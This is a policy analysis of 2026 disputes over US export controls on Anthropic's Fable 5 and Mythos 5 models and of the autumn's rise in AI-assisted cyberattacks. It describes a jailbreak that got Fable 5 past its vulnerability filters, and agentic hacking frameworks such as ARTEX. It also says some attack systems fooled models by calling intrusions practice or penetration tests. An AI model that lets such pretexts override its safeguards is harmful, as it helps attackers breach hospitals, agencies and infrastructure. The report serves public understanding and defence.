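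| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The bureau had not treated remote use of software as an export |

The last theory fits the letter best but conflicts with the bureau's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. The bill strongly suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

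The Commerce Department's best reply is that a foreign developer could distill the model, so giving that developer access comes close to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. An expert can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the compiled version that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same logic, the possibility that somebody could laboriously copy a model should not make each use of it an export.

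Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible on its face. Some answers, such as exploit code, might count as controlled technology because they help a user develop or operate something already on the control list. Nobody can tell in advance which foreign user will obtain such an answer, so a ban on all foreign use could be a precaution, but only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers. On this theory, the legality of the order depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

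On June 23, Legion, the legal AI startup with developers in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had much less to decide.

The procedure was also unusual. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but said the episode showed the danger of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as Paubox reports. An is-informed letter is useful because it is fast, but it also lets one department act against a product with hundreds of millions of users before anyone outside the department has checked the evidence.

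### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that the dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite filters meant to prevent this. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to embarrass the company. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House.

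David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said he declined. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government acted reluctantly and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. He also questioned how a company that had called Mythos a cyberweapon could dismiss such a jailbreak as not serious (Newswav's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*). IAPP cites a Politico report that describes a series of tense calls before the letter and quotes a senior official saying the White House had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate.

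Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and nearly harmless. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic saw had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that withdrawing models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

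On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The eight it listed included Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, which anyone could download. Anthropic had asked an outsider, Katie Moussouris, to examine the jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that she found it easy to perform but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

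If Anthropic's tests are right, shutting off Fable 5 did not prevent anyone from obtaining the results in Amazon's report. Officials might still reasonably have seen one gap in the filters as a sign of others, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. CAISI's praise for the safeguards is stronger evidence against Sacks's account, since CAISI is itself part of the Commerce Department, but Anthropic is the only public source for that praise.

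Several important facts have not been established. Sacks says Amodei refused to act, and Anthropic has not addressed that request in either of its two statements. Both accounts could be accurate on this point, since a company that thought a jailbreak harmless might well have declined to withdraw its main product over it. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the suspicion of China-linked access contributed, or what technical evidence officials had besides Amazon's report.

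The administration's motives are disputed too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, which made the order look like a punishment. The request to OpenAI less than two weeks later weakens that explanation, though Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was threatened with prosecution.

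### What defenders lost

The users who lost access included parts of the NSA, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, though one of them thought the agency might still have earlier versions. The Economist's defense editor, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams had lost Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing. Anthropic cut off access because of the government's order, which came a week after Trump had told national security agencies to make sure that no supplier could switch off an AI system they relied on.

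Approved American organizations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer, and Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on June 30. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but nobody has measured by how much. Under the earlier formula, shortening a five-month lead by two weeks raises the remaining exposure from 55% to 58%. This increase probably overstates the damage, because the order did not affect Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker.

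The new filter that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government also has a lasting downside for Fable 5's users, because it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The episode showed that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, but not from foreigners alone, because a provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection but not their nationality. To exclude a French student in Boston, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of every user there. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such checks.

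A future order could be more precise for restricted models, because Anthropic now knows which organizations and individuals it has approved to use them. For a public model, the choice would still be between checking every user's identity documents and shutting the model off.

### How review works now

The June 2 order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they met the deadline. On August 3 an official said the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

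Journalists learned some details after officials met technology companies on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that cheaper open models would be exempt from the review. This would spare small developers, but it would also exempt models that nobody can withdraw after release.

By September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had read it by then, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Companies that don't know the threshold for review can't plan a release around it, and may learn only at the last moment that the government objects.

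The framework was still unpublished on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. The September dispute over Britain's AI Security Institute had already raised the question of foreign sharing.

The government now has three ways to control access, and they rest on different kinds of authority.

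| Form of control | Basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Voluntary, under the June 2 order | Framework complete since August, text unpublished as of October 13 |
| Approval of customers | Agreement between developer and government | Continues for Anthropic's Specialized tier |
| Export license | Is-informed letter | Lifted on June 30, but the Commerce Department can reimpose it |

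The government has therefore kept a role in approving customers after the legal order that introduced it ended. When the license requirement for Mythos 5 ended on June 30, Anthropic kept consulting officials about which organizations should get the model, and it still vets Specialized members jointly with the government. Anthropic decides on the lower two tiers itself. For example, a bank does not need the government's consent to analyze malware with Mythos, but a firm probably does to test the systems banks use for transfers.

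The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. This is probably right for the largest developers, which can lawfully refuse a review but know that the Commerce Department can stop a release by letter. The government also continues to make requests outside the framework, such as the NSA's reported request in December about encryption research.

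The present arrangement gives officials much of the power of licensing without requiring the government to give reasons or let a developer appeal, as a true licensing system would.

### Proposals for a statutory process

Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to block and restore access to frontier models, Congress has to set standards and define a procedure. Amodei had made a similar proposal two days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only in light of an outside assessment and with protection against political favoritism. Qualified third parties would test every frontier model for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

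Under such a law, the government could not have acted against Fable 5 on June 12 without an independent assessment of Amazon's findings. Anthropic's later tests suggest that such an assessment might have prevented the shutdown. But assessments take time, and an attacker with a serious jailbreak could build exploits overnight. A workable statute would probably need to allow a short emergency suspension that lapses unless an outside assessor confirms the danger.

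Other proposals are narrower. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over hosted models, but developers would not know from that authority alone which models are too dangerous to release. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could, without a new law, publish a temporary control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the June 2 order so that the public does not have to accept claims about AI without evidence.

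Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI head Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported his earlier call for a slowdown in September.

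Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit, because Anthropic can accommodate resident evaluators and a two-month wait more easily than a new competitor can, and a rule that slows every developer tends to preserve the current leaders' positions. But the plan targets developers of frontier models, so Anthropic would be among the first companies it burdens.

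Sacks's objection also applies to the system the administration already runs. In June he defended an order that the government issued, without published standards, to a single company, and since August large developers have had a review framework that smaller ones have not been able to read. A public statute could still favor the incumbents, but their competitors would know the rules and could challenge them in court.

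## What attacks looked like once comparable models had spread

While officials and companies argued over who should approve users, models close in capability to the restricted ones became available to everyone, first GLM-5.3 and then, in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Autumn 2026 is therefore a partial test of what each side expected from their spread.

Martin reports that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defense within months rather than years. Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview implied that if attackers were held back because few of them could find and exploit flaws, attacks should increase once a model could do it for them, and some should use previously unknown flaws.

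Saxe's argument in June implied that attacks would change little, because skilled attackers could already break in and had enough zero-days. Uren expected criminals to move to open-weight models as soon as those were good enough. Lewis and Horne both saw AI as a faster way to exploit old weaknesses. A rise in attacks would count against Saxe's argument but fit the other views. Telling those views apart requires knowing which flaws the attackers exploited and which models they used.

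Until late September, Saxe seemed to be right. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Some early AI-assisted attacks were also clumsy. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware case, JadePuffer, in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and continued the attack. But the agent may have invented the bitcoin address in its ransom demand, and it scrambled the victim's data irreversibly, which leaves a victim little reason to pay.

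### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, dated November 24, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, hacking programs built around a language model. The operator sets a goal, and the framework splits it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses the next move, often against many targets at once. Most of these programs began as aids for penetration testers.

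The officials wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that the frameworks used only tools a typical attacker would have (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks were faster and cheaper than people, searched more thoroughly and learned immediately from failed attempts. They also generated a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

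A case from Argentina shows how little an attacker has to know. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) relays an account by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker named a healthcare organization and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how to look or what to look for. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, a type known since the 1990s that lets an outsider send commands to a database through an ordinary input field.

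The most widely used framework was ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published in July for authorized testing. The engineer withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of the panels, so the count doesn't measure attackers.

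Other governments reported similar attacks. Switzerland confirmed its first cases of an AI agent helping with an intrusion, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). Italy's cybersecurity agency described a system in which one AI agent assigned tasks to five others. The system compromised large numbers of machines within hours and sometimes wrote new malicious code during an attack to get past security tools. Its built-in instructions falsely described the hacking to the model as a practice exercise, a ruse similar to the one used in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

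In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. CISA agreed with the NCSC that only the speed and scale of the attacks had changed, not the attackers' methods or the targets' weaknesses.

The FBI followed on December 5 with a warning about campaigns since at least October against several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not mean the models outperform people.

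These attacks often chain together several minor configuration mistakes until the intruder has full control, so the FBI recommends closing the routes to critical systems before working down a list of flaws by severity. This advice is awkward for programs like Glasswing, because Anthropic's scanning service produces that kind of list, and the list won't include a password that a customer left in a public file.

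### Which models the attackers used

ARTEX relies on a separate model that its operator connects, which can be a version of Claude or GPT or a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' systems examined so far. They were cheap and reasonably capable, and they did not visibly resist when the operator described the work as penetration testing. Loui also said that many attackers relied on older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

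The autumn rise therefore doesn't appear to have depended on models as strong as Mythos Preview. The attackers' main gain may have come from the ARTEX framework, which appeared only weeks before GLM-5.3. If ARTEX had come out a year later, attackers using the same models might have done much less damage. The sample probably overrepresents careless attackers, since investigators can examine only the systems they find. A skilled group could have been using GLM-5.3 undetected.

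The rise in attacks doesn't prove either side right in the dispute over restriction. Most of the known attacks did not need the capability that supporters of restriction feared, so the rise is not proof that this capability had escaped. Nor can critics cite it as proof that restricting Mythos failed, because the policy was never going to stop people from running cheaper models on public tools.

The NCSC also named "illegal API resellers" as a source of models. They sell access to a closed model without the provider's permission, for example through stolen keys or accounts opened under false names. The provider sees only the reseller's account, so its identity checks don't cover the buyer. If the provider closes the account, the reseller can move its customers to another.

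Neither Johnson nor Martin says how many attacks used resold access, which is a failure of access control, and how many used open-weight models, which bypass it. The FBI lists Claude and GPT only by family, so its list does not show whether anyone resold the restricted versions. This matters because a reseller with an approved Mythos account would be far more dangerous than one selling a filtered public model.

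### How much of the rise AI explains

The NCSC and CISA published no totals. CISA did not separate attempts from successful break-ins, and a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. AI is the suspected cause of many of the breaches, and *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) links to a Wall Street Journal report connecting ARTEX with hacks in Japan.

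Better reporting could account for part of an increase this large, but is unlikely to account for all of it. A single break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file separate reports. Companies that read about a wave of attacks may search their records and find older intrusions. Broader reporting rules or stricter enforcement by the regulator would also raise the count. The PHP emergency is an unlikely cause because those flaws became public only on October 20.

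Identifying an AI agent is difficult too. The FBI tells investigators to look for sudden bursts of traffic, failed requests that change within seconds, and the word "artex" in file names or in the labels that programs send to websites. A careful operator can remove the word. Ordinary automated tools also produce bursts of traffic, and investigators who have just received a warning about ARTEX will look harder for it. The recorded number of AI attacks could therefore grow faster than the real number, or fall well short of it.

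Even official accounts of a single case can differ. The FBI said in a November alert that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a supplier of business software, "enabled access to" more than 2,250 organizations' cloud accounts. Six days later, the version reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) said only that the attackers had tried to sign in to them. Microsoft also describes attempts, so the later version is more likely to be right.

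In mid-November, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic, several large banks and some of the NSA's internal systems. Many people suspected AI-driven attacks, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX. By December, officials had attributed most of them to technical problems, although the Agriculture Department reported a security incident (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Johnson writes that defenders' rush to install patches for flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the outages.

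### Withholding a discovery instead of a model

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), released on the day of the FBI's warning, says that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms.

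The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that the US government briefed Britain's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Neither the companies nor the NCSC saw an immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

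A mathematical idea is even harder to keep secret than a model. It may fit on a few pages, so a thief would not have to copy a large file of model weights or rent the chips to run it. A provider can cut off access to a model by closing a customer's account, but it has no way to take back an idea that someone has learned.

Defenders can protect themselves from these weaknesses without revealing them to attackers, whereas a patch for an ordinary software flaw shows attackers what was wrong. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. An organization can switch to those standards without learning what is wrong with the old algorithms.

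Other people can rediscover a weakness in a published algorithm, because a researcher in another country can study the algorithm without access to the target. Two companies had already found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too, whether or not the two found the same one. The announcement also helps other researchers, because they now know that there is something to find and which standards to leave aside.

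Both companies moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027. If the lag of about five months measured for hacking also applies to mathematics, which is only a guess, other people could have models capable of the discovery by about May, before that deadline. Many organizations will take longer to switch than two AI companies with expert staff. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them later if the weakness turns out to affect secrecy, so a late switch would not protect messages already sent.

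The government's early knowledge creates the same conflict as knowing about a zero-day, between protecting its own networks and spying on others. On December 2 the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. An agency with the details could also use them to read the messages of foreign governments that had not switched. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so. Those governments must still decide how urgently to switch without seeing the mathematics.

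Separately, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on November 30. One describes a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, and the newer US standards rely on problems of this kind. The other three support the security of some lattice systems. Outside cryptographers could examine the published work, and a review panel found that the attack does not break the US standards. Outsiders can't examine the undisclosed weaknesses in the same way, so they have to rely on the companies and on the governments that the companies or their allies have briefed.

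### Crime, state operations and infrastructure

The evidence of change is strongest for ordinary crime. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, criminals using ARTEX stole personal data on about 67,000 people. Italy's agency concluded that the frameworks let less experienced attackers do what used to require skill and resources. This supports Saxe's September view over his June one.

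But criminals still have to learn to use the tools. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free in order to learn. Gray is watching for services that run the whole attack for a fee, as ransomware gangs already do for less skilled partners. Such services would remove most of the need for skill, and no restriction on Mythos would stop them if they ran on open-weight models.

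States used the same public tools. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in the ConnectWise attack and sometimes gained powerful cloud access less than three hours after choosing a target. CrowdStrike linked another China-based group, Vapor Panda, to a campaign against more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries. The group managed to plant malware at nine of them. People still chose the targets and supervised the work.

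These cases show that a state can benefit from AI without the strongest model, but they reveal little about what the strongest model adds. Investigators are most likely to catch noisy campaigns against many targets. An intelligence service using a Mythos-class model against one carefully chosen ministry would try to avoid detection. Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced AI operations to remain with capable states that can adapt models or build their own, but the autumn's public record is not enough to confirm or refute that.

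CISA and the Swiss authorities both confirmed incidents at organizations that run critical infrastructure. Such incidents could include anything from reading a water company's email to shutting off the water. Neither CISA's alert nor the FBI's December warning describes a blackout or a failed water supply. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the agency's head forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, which suggests he thinks the worst cases are still to come.

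Nobody can know what would have happened that autumn if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. Criminals might have started their attacks months earlier, or hospitals and small suppliers might have used the model to fix weaknesses that attackers later exploited. Few new flaws appeared in the NCSC's cases, perhaps because Glasswing's members had fixed those that attackers would otherwise have found, or perhaps because attackers didn't need new flaws while old ones remained unfixed.

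Investigators could narrow this down by publishing which flaws attackers tried in each case, including the attempts that failed. If many attempts failed because users had installed fixes for flaws that Mythos found first, the head start helped. The count would still leave out attackers who found no usable flaw in a patched browser and chose another target.
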